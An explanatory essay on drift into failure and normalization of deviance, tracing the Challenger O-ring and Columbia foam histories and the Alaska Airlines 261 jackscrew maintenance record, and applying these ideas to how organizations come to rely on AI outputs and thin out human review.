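# Drift into Failure and Normalization of Deviance in Organizations That Depend on AI

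## What a safety margin is and how organizations come to depend on AI

Drift into failure is a slow movement toward an accident through small, locally reasonable adaptations, with no single broken part or bad decision behind it. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker gave the idea its general form, building on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way a work group comes to accept a departure from its own expectations after analyzing it repeatedly and seeing no disaster.

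Both ideas are older than the AI systems that organizations now use to write, sort and act for them. They apply to those systems because users repeatedly have to decide how closely to check the output, and on most days a slightly lighter check does no harm.

### Safety margins in bridges and clinics

As an organization drifts, it loses safety margin, the distance between how people actually run a system and the point at which it would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman used a bridge to explain the idea in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident. If engineers want a bridge to carry a certain load without any beam cracking or bending permanently, they may build it to withstand three times that load, a safety factor of three. The extra strength allows for heavier loads than they forecast and hidden flaws in the material.

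If the expected load comes onto the new bridge and a crack runs a third of the way through a beam, Feynman argued, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design allowed for no crack. This is true even if the crack would have to be three times as deep to break the beam. NASA officials reasoned differently about the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded a seal to a depth of a third of its radius, and an experiment had shown that a seal failed only when cut a full radius deep, so the officials claimed a safety factor of three. But nobody understood the erosion well enough to say that it would stop at a third the next time.

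Organizations keep margins too, such as a spare day before a software release or a colleague on call. A well-studied example is the second reader in breast screening. Two radiologists read each mammogram in standard European practice, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news report on a large Swedish trial. If each reader missed one cancer in five, and their misses were independent, both would miss only one in twenty-five. Real pairs of readers gain less because a faint tumor is hard for both to see. According to estimates in the same report, 20–30% of the cancers that turn up between two screenings could have been spotted on the earlier mammogram.

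### Why organizations spend their margins

A safety margin costs money every day, but its benefit is rarely visible. Of the 52,872 women in the Swedish trial who had the usual two readers, 355 had a cancer found at screening or in the following two years. For more than 99 women in 100, the second radiologist had no cancer to catch. The accounts show the second reader's salary every month but not the few cancers that only the second reader would have found.

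The title of Repenning and Sterman's 2001 paper on process improvement in companies, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, states the difficulty. In MIT Sloan's account of his later work, Repenning extends the point to safety, especially in high-risk industries where feedback comes late. A manager who removes a safety check sees the saving that quarter, but if removing it was a mistake, the evidence may arrive after the manager has changed jobs.

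*How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998), a physician's short treatise on accidents, describes hazardous systems as having many layers of defense, from backup equipment to training and work rules. Such systems always contain flaws, but they keep running because the layers overlap and people make them work anyway. Removing one layer usually has no immediate effect, which makes it easier to remove the next.

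Production pressure is the constant influence of cost, schedule and competition on decisions about safety. *Production Pressures* (Carayon, 2007) illustrates it with a hospital case. An anesthesiologist scheduled to assist at a patient's electroconvulsive therapy called in sick. The service had no plan for absences and rarely cancelled a case. It asked a second anesthesiologist, already supervising three nurse anesthetists in surgery, to step in for the procedure, which normally took less than ten minutes. He protested, then agreed. In the rush he took the wrong vial from the refrigerator and gave a longer-acting muscle relaxant than he intended, an error he had never made before. The patient needed help with breathing for about half an hour but suffered no lasting harm.

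It is hard to blame anyone here. The staff wanted to treat a patient who had already arrived, and the hospital had not paid for a spare anesthesiologist on a day when it turned out to need one. The pressure was not unusual either. Carayon cites a 1994 survey of Californian anesthesiologists by Gaba and colleagues, who defined production pressure as incentives "to place production, not safety, as their primary priority". In the survey, 49% of respondents had seen a colleague pressed to give anesthesia in a way they considered unsafe.

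Starbuck and Milliken (1988) argued in *Challenger* that repeated successes change decision-makers' beliefs about the odds of success, and that engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, keep fine-tuning the system based on those beliefs. The fine-tuning lowers the chance of success and continues until something serious breaks.

An organization that never used any of its safety margin would get very little done, and some margins are waste. But it gets into trouble when it uses margin without knowing how much is left. New technology, which in many offices now means AI, makes that harder to know. Cook observed that a low accident rate encourages organizations to adopt new technology to eliminate small, frequent failures, and that the change may make rare and much larger failures possible.

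### What AI does inside organizations, and what people still check

As of August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI daily in their jobs and 32% used it at least a few times a week, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A year earlier, 23% used it at least a few times a week, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, also from Gallup. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found in a US Census Bureau survey that 18% of firms had AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%, because large firms use AI more.

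Human review, in which a person checks an AI output or action before it takes effect, is a margin in the same sense as the second radiologist. It works only if the reviewer is free in practice to say no. Carayon recalls a study of the NUMMI car plant, where assembly line workers had permission to stop the line when they hit a problem. Anyone who did so became known as the weak link and felt they had let down the workers further along, so the permission gave workers little real freedom to stop the line.

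How much human review covers depends on what the AI is used for. The most familiar use is drafting. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reported from Gallup's data that people who use AI in the office most often use it for writing and editing or for research. A person who writes a report does much of the checking while writing. The writer looks up a figure, notices that two paragraphs conflict, and can later tell a supervisor where a claim came from. When an AI system writes the draft, the person starts checking with a finished text. They read it and correct what looks wrong, which is a different task from checking that each statement is supported.

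Using AI to summarize documents removes more of the safety margin. A human assistant who summarized a 200-page file for a manager had read it and could answer a question about page 140. The manager trusted the summary because they knew the assistant, and could test that trust by asking questions. With an AI summary, the manager can check whether it makes sense and fits what they already know. But somebody has to open the file to find out what the summary omits, even though it was meant to save them from doing so. Bonney and colleagues list writing, document analysis and information search as workers' main uses of AI.

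Filtering and ranking determine which items a person looks at. The Swedish trial is the best-measured example. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to ordinary double reading, in which two radiologists check every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk. Low-risk images went to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. About 90% of the examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

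In the trial, radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The rate of cancers found between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ecancer report calls this a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so it is safer to conclude only that AI screening did no worse on this measure.

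In this trial, researchers gave up a safety margin and measured what they gained. A company that uses software to rank job applications or customer complaints is unlikely to run a trial of that size first. The items at the bottom of its list may get no human reader, whereas at least one radiologist read every woman's mammogram in the Swedish trial. The trial was limited to one country, one AI system and one type of mammography device, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

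The newest of the four jobs is that of the AI agent, which takes actions itself, such as running commands or changing files, over many steps toward a goal that a person has set. A programmer working by hand chooses each file to change and each command to run, while one using an agent mostly decides what to build and then looks at the result. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). On average, the agent took around ten actions per instruction, and sometimes more than a hundred.

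Expert users' sessions averaged about twelve actions and 3,200 words of output per instruction, against five actions and 600 words for novices. The people best equipped to judge each step therefore have the most work to judge at once. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because Anthropic makes the agent and used an AI model to do the classifying. They probably understate how much work happens without a person choosing the steps, because Anthropic left out sessions that ran without a person in the conversation, which it describes as a substantial share of activity.

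### The switch-off test

An AI-dependent organization is one whose ordinary decisions rely on AI outputs that it could not readily replace or fully recheck. An organization can use AI a great deal without depending on it in this way. Asking what would stop, and what would carry on unchecked, if somebody switched the AI off for a week helps to tell the difference.

Without AI, an office that uses it to draft letters would just take longer to write them. A screening program run on the Swedish model would have more trouble. If AI has cut its readings by 44%, going back to two readers for every woman would take 1/0.56, or nearly 1.8 times, the readings its radiologists currently perform. If all its radiologists are still available, the program could do the extra readings, though the week would be expensive. But much of AI's appeal is that it frees radiologists for other work. Gommers told ecancer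 that the results could justify using AI to ease workloads and let radiologists focus on other clinical tasks. Once those tasks have filled the time, the program can either postpone screenings or send most mammograms to one reader with no AI. Patients would notice a postponement, but they would see no sign of the change to single reading without AI.

A software company could also fail the test if its programmers could still write code by hand but didn't understand the AI agents' code well enough to change it safely. They would have to freeze the product for the week or release changes that nobody could vouch for.

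The test is rough, because a week is too short to show whether people have lost a skill or are only out of practice. Dependence is also not a fault in itself. Hospitals depend on electricity, but they know this and keep generators. On present figures, most organizations would probably get through the week without much damage. Gallup found in May 2026 that only 14% of employees in organizations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Among the firms that Bonney and colleagues counted as users, 57% had AI in three business functions or fewer. But losing AI in even one function can do serious damage if that function decides which scans get a second look.

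An organization can come to depend on AI without ever deciding to. It drops a second check in one department and gives a reviewer other duties in the next, each time pointing to a good record. This resembles the histories of known accidents, but the likeness may be superficial. It is an open question whether reliance on AI outputs grows by the same incremental process that preceded those accidents, and whether that process helps explain gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over institutions step by step, without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces their part in them. The answers could differ, because an accident ends the drift publicly and leads to an inquiry, whereas an institution may keep working rather well as people lose influence over it.

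## Normalization of deviance in the Challenger and Columbia accidents

Diane Vaughan at first thought the Challenger accident was a case of misconduct. NASA had flown the shuttle for years while hot gas damaged its booster seals, and the official inquiry seemed to show that managers broke rules to stay on schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that she closely studied the three most controversial violations and found that all three actions had followed NASA's rules. She dropped her hypothesis and now had to explain how people who followed procedure came to launch a shuttle that broke apart after 73 seconds, killing its crew of seven.

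### Vaughan's definition and the five steps

In Vaughan's account, the deviance that a work group comes to accept starts in the hardware, when a part behaves in a way that its design did not allow. Outsiders see the group's decisions as deviant too, but only after the accident. The people who made those decisions thought they were doing their jobs properly.

In NASA's records on the boosters from 1977 to 1985, Vaughan found a sequence of five steps that recurred from launch to launch:

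1. After a flight, engineers find damage that could be a signal of danger.
2. They recognize it officially as a deviation from what the design should do.
3. They look for the cause and test how much damage the part can take.
4. They redefine the damage as an acceptable risk, often with a number attached.
5. The shuttle flies again and returns, and engineers judge the next damage by the new norm.

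The first acceptance gave engineers a number to use as a precedent, and every safe return strengthened that precedent. Vaughan calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

She attributes the group's willingness to keep going to what she calls the culture of production. Budget cuts had pushed NASA to run the shuttle like a business and measure success by efficiency. Engineers adapted easily because their training and earlier jobs had taught them to expect tight budgets and to settle for a design that was good enough. Trading off cost, schedule and safety was ordinary work for managers and engineers. One booster manager told her that faulty parachutes took up far more time than the seals because a booster that sank cost NASA money, whereas "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings."

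Vaughan (2006) points out in *Changing NASA* that NASA did halt flights for faults that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. The seals never looked that dangerous to the people who could have stopped the flights, partly because of structural secrecy, in which reports lost details and expressions of doubt as they moved up the hierarchy.

### The O-ring record from 1981 to 1985

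Each booster consisted of steel segments that workers stacked at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between these segments, called a "field joint", behind a layer of putty. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

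On the second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in the field joints of a recovered booster. Yet the readiness reviews for the next flight did not cover it, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, gave it no tracking number. Thiokol did analyze the problem, testing the putty the following year, but this first round was less orderly than Vaughan's five steps suggest.

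In December 1982 Marshall formally stopped counting the second ring as a backup because tests had shown that the joint opened as pressure rose, which could leave that ring loose. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983. Several of them still believed the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

The full sequence appears after a February 1984 flight, when engineers found erosion in two joints. Thiokol filed a problem report and calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch.

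Marshall presented these figures at NASA's top-level readiness review in March 1984 and recommended that the next shuttle fly, "accepting possibility of some O-ring gas impingement". The margin between the worst erosion Thiokol expected and the depth cut away in the test was five thousandths of an inch.

A leak test meant to make the joints safer was making the damage more common. Before launch, technicians blew air between the two rings to check for leaks, and in 1984 they raised the pressure in the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch so that the putty could not hide a bad seal. The air also blew holes in the putty, and hot gas later passed through them. Only one field joint was damaged in the first nine flights, but after the change, over half of the missions had field joint damage. Engineers at both NASA and Thiokol knew of the link but kept the higher pressure to be sure that the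 joint passed its test.

On January 24, 1985, a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Soot got past primary rings in both boosters, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely and that the next flight might show the same behavior, but concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". Thiokol then ran bench tests on how fast a squeezed ring springs back. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

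Worse damage was found in June 1985, in a nozzle joint from an April flight. The primary ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and gas had begun to erode the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint in July and then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last. He reasoned that the old, lower-pressure leak test had missed a bad ring in the nozzle, and that the higher-pressure test would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked him why anyone still trusted the erosion analysis for the field joints after the nozzle damage had shown the same kind of analysis to be wrong.

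The Commission's members were angry about the waivers, which sounded to them like a decision to ignore the launch constraint. Vaughan found that a waiver at NASA was a signed document allowing an exception to a rule after an extra review. She is right about the term, but that does not excuse everything that happened. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the managers there did not know that this one existed.

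In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to list the erosion problem as closed in its tracking system, although engineers were still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." An entry dated January 23, 1986, five days before the launch, marked the problem as closed. Mulloy later called the entry an error.

### The teleconference and what the flight data could have shown

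On the evening of January 27, with a forecast of about 26°F for launch time, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F. They took that limit from the coldest flight so far, which had also produced the soot that alarmed them most, so even the engineers trying to stop the launch were using an accepted deviation as their norm.

Witnesses told the Commission what happened next. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that under it NASA might have to wait until April. Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to confer and took thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told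 Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation.

Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night he was looking for proof that the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. When somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he could not.

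The participants had some data, but they compared only the flights with damaged joints, which were scattered between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. Including the undamaged flights reveals the pattern. By the Commission's count, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because it uses a cutoff chosen after seeing the data.

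Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, avoided this problem by fitting a curve to the whole temperature range. They applied logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with a measured quantity, to the 23 earlier launches with usable data (one pair of boosters had sunk). They found strong evidence that cold increased damage, and estimated at least a 13% probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F, the joint temperature at Challenger's launch. Waiting for 60°F would have lowered that minimum to 2%.

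The estimate for 31°F extrapolates to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, so the exact figure is not very reliable. But the comparison was possible before the accident, and it would have given Boisjoly the number he lacked. It is less clear whether he could have produced it that night. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a safety consultancy's account of the case, notes that nobody knows how much of the data NASA or Thiokol had collected in one place. If the true risk was close to 13%, Challenger would probably have returned safely, and 31°F would have become the coldest temperature for a successful launch.

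### Foam and the loss of Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint and made other reforms after 1986. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and another crew of seven died. A piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch.

The design did not permit the tank to shed foam, just as it did not permit gas to reach the O-rings. But as Vaughan explains, engineers had expected from the start that a launch would damage some of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, and NASA had budgeted for replacing them. When foam damaged tiles on the first flight in 1981, engineers classed it as a maintenance problem. Hardly anyone saw a danger that needed explaining away, so the first three steps of her sequence were much shorter than for the O-rings. Boisjoly and others had left a trail of memos expressing concern about the O-rings, but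 Vaughan found no such trail about the foam before the Columbia accident.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found, in findings reprinted by Spaceflight Now, that the shuttle's external tank had lost foam on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images. Foam had come off the left bipod ramp, the part of the tank that shed the fatal piece, on 7 of 72 missions. In Vaughan's terms, a signal that frequent becomes routine, and people start to take it to mean that the machine is working as usual.

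The last warning came late in 2002, when a large piece of foam from the bipod area hit one of Atlantis's boosters. According to Spaceflight Now, managers ordered engineers to study a redesign but did not declare an "in-flight anomaly", the category for a problem that needed formal attention. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) linked the decision to keep flying to the deadline for a section of the International Space Station. During Columbia's flight, some engineers raised concerns, but managers who believed that foam could not hurt the orbiter prevailed.

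Two things complicate the parallel. NASA did not know about some of the earlier bipod foam losses until investigators reviewed old footage. At a 2003 briefing published by SpaceRef, an investigator said this might mean that people had come to accept the losses or that nobody had been watching for them. Only the first would be normalization. Vaughan also worked for the Board and wrote most of its chapter comparing the two accidents, so the Board's agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation.

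### Mistake, misconduct and responsibility

Vaughan argued against the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which a manager knows the danger, weighs it against the schedule and breaks the rules anyway. Thiokol and Marshall examined the seals repeatedly and wrote down their reasons for flying, so negligence does not fit the O-ring history well either, if negligence means failing to look.

Vaughan's best evidence is that the engineers who opposed the launch had themselves prepared the earlier charts calling the erosion acceptable. Feynman had compared the repeated flights to Russian roulette and was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" in the booster documents. Vaughan found the same words in the charts for other shuttle parts. A NASA procedure written before the first flight required engineers to decide whether the remaining risks were acceptable, so the phrase showed that they had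 followed the procedure. Knowingly gambling on the launch would also have made little sense, since losing a shuttle grounded the program for almost three years and a warmer day was not far off.

She pushes the argument too far in places. She treats Boisjoly's 1985 warning of a "catastrophe" as routine language, because NASA used that word as an official category and more than 700 shuttle parts had the same classification as the boosters. But in the memo, which the Commission quotes at length, Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is not wording the category required.

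Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, blamed particular managers' decisions. Boisjoly testified that the launch was "clearly a management decision" and that nobody had asked for his view on the final chart. McDonald argued for a delay that night and later wrote a book in which, according to Aerossurance, he accuses some people at NASA and Thiokol of being untruthful. The Commission concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center.

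Critics say that Vaughan's account leaves nobody responsible, because it attributes the decision to launch Challenger to a culture rather than to particular people. Vaughan answers, in a passage of her book quoted in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that mistakes are "socially organized and systematically produced". If a few bad managers were replaced, their successors would have the same budgets, reports and precedents. The Columbia accident gives her answer some support, because different people made a similar series of decisions 17 years after Challenger.

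Both sides are partly right because they explain different decisions. Normalization explains well why so many competent people accepted erosion between 1981 and 1985, and it helps to explain why Mulloy found the engineers' objection weak. It does much less to excuse how managers handled the objection. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, testified that he chose not to pass Thiokol's concern to the next level of management. William Lucas, Marshall's director, said he would have objected to the launch had he known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. Whatever the culture, Reinartz could have phoned Lucas and the next level of management to tell them about the engineers' objection.

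### Is a skipped checklist normalization?

Under Vaughan's definition, normalization of deviance requires people to identify a deviation, examine it and conclude that it is safe. If nurses on a busy ward stop using a checklist without ever discussing it, they have broken a rule, perhaps for good reasons, and formed a habit, but their case doesn't meet this definition. It would be much closer to NASA's if they reviewed a month of records, found no harm and agreed that the checklist was unnecessary.

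The difference affects the remedy. A supervisor can enforce the checklist or shorten it, but stricter enforcement would have done little about the O-ring erosion, because following the procedures led to the approval to fly.

Many later writers use the term for both. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes it as people becoming less sensitive to departures from standard procedures as they repeat them without bad consequences. Its examples include clinicians who disconnect a patient's monitors early to speed up work in the operating room, and firefighters who skip safety checks before entering a damaged building.

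The reviewers searched four databases in February 2021 and narrowed 147 records to 33 papers on high-risk industries, 14 of them on healthcare. They excluded papers that dealt only with the shuttle. They identified seven recurring themes in the remaining papers, including production pressure, leadership and a lack of negative consequences, and arranged them in a cycle in which each harmless deviation makes the next one easier. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, but the normalization of risk came up in only 3, compared with 8 of the 9 papers on energy and process industries.

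These counts show what authors discuss when they use the concept, but they don't measure how common normalization is or how often it leads to an accident. Thirteen of the 33 papers are conceptual articles, and many others work backward from an accident or a malpractice claim. The reviewers used no tool to grade the quality of the studies because most of the literature contained little that such a tool could assess. A test of the theory would also need to include organizations that accepted a deviation after careful analysis and turned out to be right, which accident reports don't cover.

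## Drift into failure: how small reasonable steps use up a safety margin

The engineers Vaughan studied knew that the O-rings were eroding and had to decide whether to accept it. In other organizations, the margin shrinks without anyone noticing a deviation, because the rules change along with the practice. A mechanic who greases an aircraft part every 2,550 flight hours may be following the approved schedule, even if the approved interval was 500 hours nine years earlier. Dekker developed the theory of drift into failure to explain accidents that develop this way, building on the work of three earlier writers.

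### Incubation, migration and practical drift

The British sociologist Barry Turner read official reports on 84 accidents for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He concluded that a disaster usually has an "incubation period", often years long, in which events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard build up, but nobody notices them or sees how they fit together. For example, a heap of coal mine waste slid onto a village school at Aberfan in Wales in 1966 and killed 144 people. Heaps there had slipped before, and residents had complained. Turner's idea explains missed warnings better than it explains why an organization keeps moving toward danger.

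In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety scientist Jens Rasmussen gave a reason for this drift. He drew the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Past the economic boundary, the work costs more than the organization can afford. Past the workload boundary, it demands more effort than people can sustain. Past the boundary of acceptable performance, people lose control of the hazard and may have an accident if they cannot get back across it in time.

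Instructions never settle every detail of a job, so people try out variations, which Rasmussen compared to the Brownian motion of gas molecules. Two steady pressures move these variations toward the boundary of acceptable performance. Managers want efficiency, which pushes work away from the economic boundary, and workers look for easier methods, which pushes it away from the workload boundary. People often can't tell how close they are to an accident, whereas a firm can see a loss in its accounts and a worker can feel exhaustion.

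In Rasmussen's view, safety campaigns push against this drift, but only while somebody keeps them up. He also doubted that adding margin would help much, because people adapt to it and use it up. Backup defenses can make the boundary harder to see, because whether one worker's shortcut is safe depends on which shortcuts people in other departments have taken. Rasmussen's example was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people in charge of cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and the ship's operation had each tried to cut costs in their own area, and none could see the combined effect.

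In *Friendly Fire* (2000), US Army officer Scott Snook studied how units adapting separately contributed to an accident in 1994, when two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Commanders had written rules for a closely coordinated operation, but over three mostly quiet years each unit adapted the rules to its own work. The helicopters, for instance, regularly entered the no-fly zone before the fighters had swept it. Snook called this slow separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift". It did little harm while the units rarely depended on each other. On the day of the shootdown, they did depend on each other, and the fighter pilots assumed that everyone else was still following the original rules.

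### The maintenance of Alaska Airlines flight 261

Dekker's main example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-83 that crashed into the Pacific off California on January 31, 2000, killing all 88 people on board. Pilots trim an MD-83 by changing the angle of the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. A motor turns a long screw, the jackscrew, inside a nut mounted in the tail fin. As the screw moves up or down through the nut, it raises or lowers the front of the stabilizer. The nut is made of softer metal than the screw, so the nut is the part that wears. On flight 261 the nut's threads had worn away, and the crew could no longer control whether the nose pointed up or down.

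The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, published its findings in *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003). Two maintenance jobs protected the nut. Mechanics had to grease the jackscrew regularly, and less often they had to do an "end play check", which measures the slack between screw and nut as a sign of wear. Alaska Airlines changed its greasing interval five times in eleven years:

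| Year | Flight hours between greasings | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | |
| 1987 | 500 | −29% |
| 1988 | 1,000 | +100% |
| 1991 | 1,200 | +20% |
| 1994 | 1,600 | +33% |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | +59% |

The interval between end play checks grew from 5,000 flight hours in 1985 to about 6,400 in 1988 and about 9,550 in 1996.

*Drifting into failure* (Dekker, 2013) lists five features, taken from Dekker's 2011 book, that together may characterize drift: scarcity and competition, small steps, sensitive dependence on initial conditions, unruly technology, and a protective structure that contributes to the failure. Flight 261 illustrates all five, though some better than others.

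**Scarcity and competition.** In an earlier paper, *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker points out that greasing the jackscrew every 300 to 350 hours, as the design documents of the 1960s specified, could have grounded an aircraft every few weeks, and a grounded aircraft earns nothing. An airline sees the savings from a longer interval immediately but not the loss of safety, which Dekker calls a feedback imbalance. The mechanics' notes from the accident aircraft's last end play check, in September 1997, clearly show time pressure, with "PANIC" written beside an entry about ordering parts. There is less evidence about why managers set the intervals they did. The NTSB could not establish what justification, if any, the airline had presented for the extensions of 1988, 1991 and 1994.

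Suppose an organization cuts a safety margin by 1% of its current size every month. After *n* months, 0.99ⁿ of the original margin is left, which is 89% after one year, about 55% after five years and 30% after ten. Anyone who compares one month with the last sees a change of 1%, which is too small to stand out in most measurements. The 45% loss after five years appears only in a comparison with the original margin, which few people may remember by then.

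Alaska Airlines' greasing interval grew to 5.1 times its 1987 length by July 1996, equivalent to steady growth of 1.5% a month. But it grew in four jumps, the smallest of which was 20% and one of which doubled the interval. Steps that large are noticeable, so their size can't explain why they met so little resistance. The way the airline scheduled the work is a better explanation.

**Initial conditions.** In chaos theory, "sensitive dependence on initial conditions" means that a tiny difference at the start can lead to a large one later. In 1988 Alaska Airlines scheduled jackscrew greasing for every eighth A check, a routine inspection then due every 125 flight hours. When it later extended the A check interval to 150 hours and then to 200, the greasing interval automatically rose from 1,000 hours to 1,200 and then to 1,600. Managers were deciding on a whole package of tasks, of which greasing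 the jackscrew was one.

The airline also set some maintenance limits in months, although the nut wears with use. In 1996 it extended the interval between end play checks from 26 months to 30, an increase of 15%. By then its aircraft were flying more each month, so the flight hours between checks rose by about half. The clerical choice to count months had large consequences because it changed the effect of later decisions, though chaos theory seems too grand a term for this.

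Dekker uses Brian Wynne's phrase **"unruly technology"** for technology that keeps behaving in ways its designers did not foresee. The manufacturer, Douglas, expected the nut on the DC-9, the MD-80's predecessor, to wear by about 0.001 inches per 1,000 flight hours. By early 1967, less than two years after the DC-9 entered service, airlines had reported six jackscrews wearing 5.6 to 7.3 times as fast as expected. Douglas hardened the screw, introduced the end play check and set a limit of 0.040 inches of slack. After the accident, the NTSB found that the check's readings could be wrong by as much as 0.030 inches, three-quarters of the limit.

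**The protective structure.** Committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators write the maintenance guidance for each aircraft type. In 1996, new guidance for the MD-80 raised the recommended greasing interval from 600–900 flight hours to 3,600. The committee extended the intervals for a whole group of tasks without analyzing each one or consulting the manufacturer's design engineers. Alaska Airlines cited the new figure to justify its own extension, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspector accepted it.

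The airline's interval of 2,550 hours was well within the official recommendation. The airline could rely on the manufacturer and the FAA, although none of the three had studied what the longer interval would do to this nut. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reports that the Board also found the FAA's surveillance of the airline had been deficient for at least several years.

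### Local rationality at the last end play check

Dekker explains such decisions by local rationality, the principle that people's decisions made sense given what they knew, wanted and attended to at the time. *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) applies this principle to accident investigation, where an investigator who finds an error still has to work out why it did not look like one to the person who made it.

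On September 27, 1997, a mechanic and an inspector measured the slack in the accident aircraft's jackscrew at 0.040 inches, the maximum allowed. The inspector wrote an instruction to replace the nut, but the airline kept no spare jackscrews. Three days later the lead mechanic on another shift crossed the instruction out and ordered a new measurement. His team got 0.033 inches five times, and the aircraft left on October 2. He told investigators that the first reading had been within the limit, so nobody should have reported a problem.

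His decision was defensible given the figures in the manuals. The aircraft flew nearly 9,000 more hours before the crash. At the expected rate of wear, those hours would have added only 0.009 inches of slack. The NTSB later calculated that the threads would start to give way at about 0.093 inches of wear.

But the inspector had read the same manuals and thought 0.040 inches was "right on the edge", especially with the next check more than two years away. The mechanic told investigators that he had never seen so much wear on the airline's MD-80s, some of them three times as old. The nut's slack when new was not recorded. If it was 0.007 inches, as the Board assumed for other nuts without a recorded starting value, a reading of 0.040 after 17,699 hours meant the nut was wearing almost twice as fast as expected. Nobody was tracking the rate, because the rules did not require anyone to record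 readings within the limit. Local rationality explains how a competent person could release the aircraft even though another had already seen a reason not to.

### What "emergent" means

Dekker describes failure as partly emergent. *The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) explains that emergent properties arise from the interactions between a system's parts and are not found in any single part. The paper also distinguishes complicated systems from complex ones. A jet airliner is complicated, because engineers can take it apart, put it back together and in principle describe it completely. It becomes part of a complex system when it enters service, with schedules to meet and with crews, regulators and mechanics who respond to one another and each know only their own part of the work.

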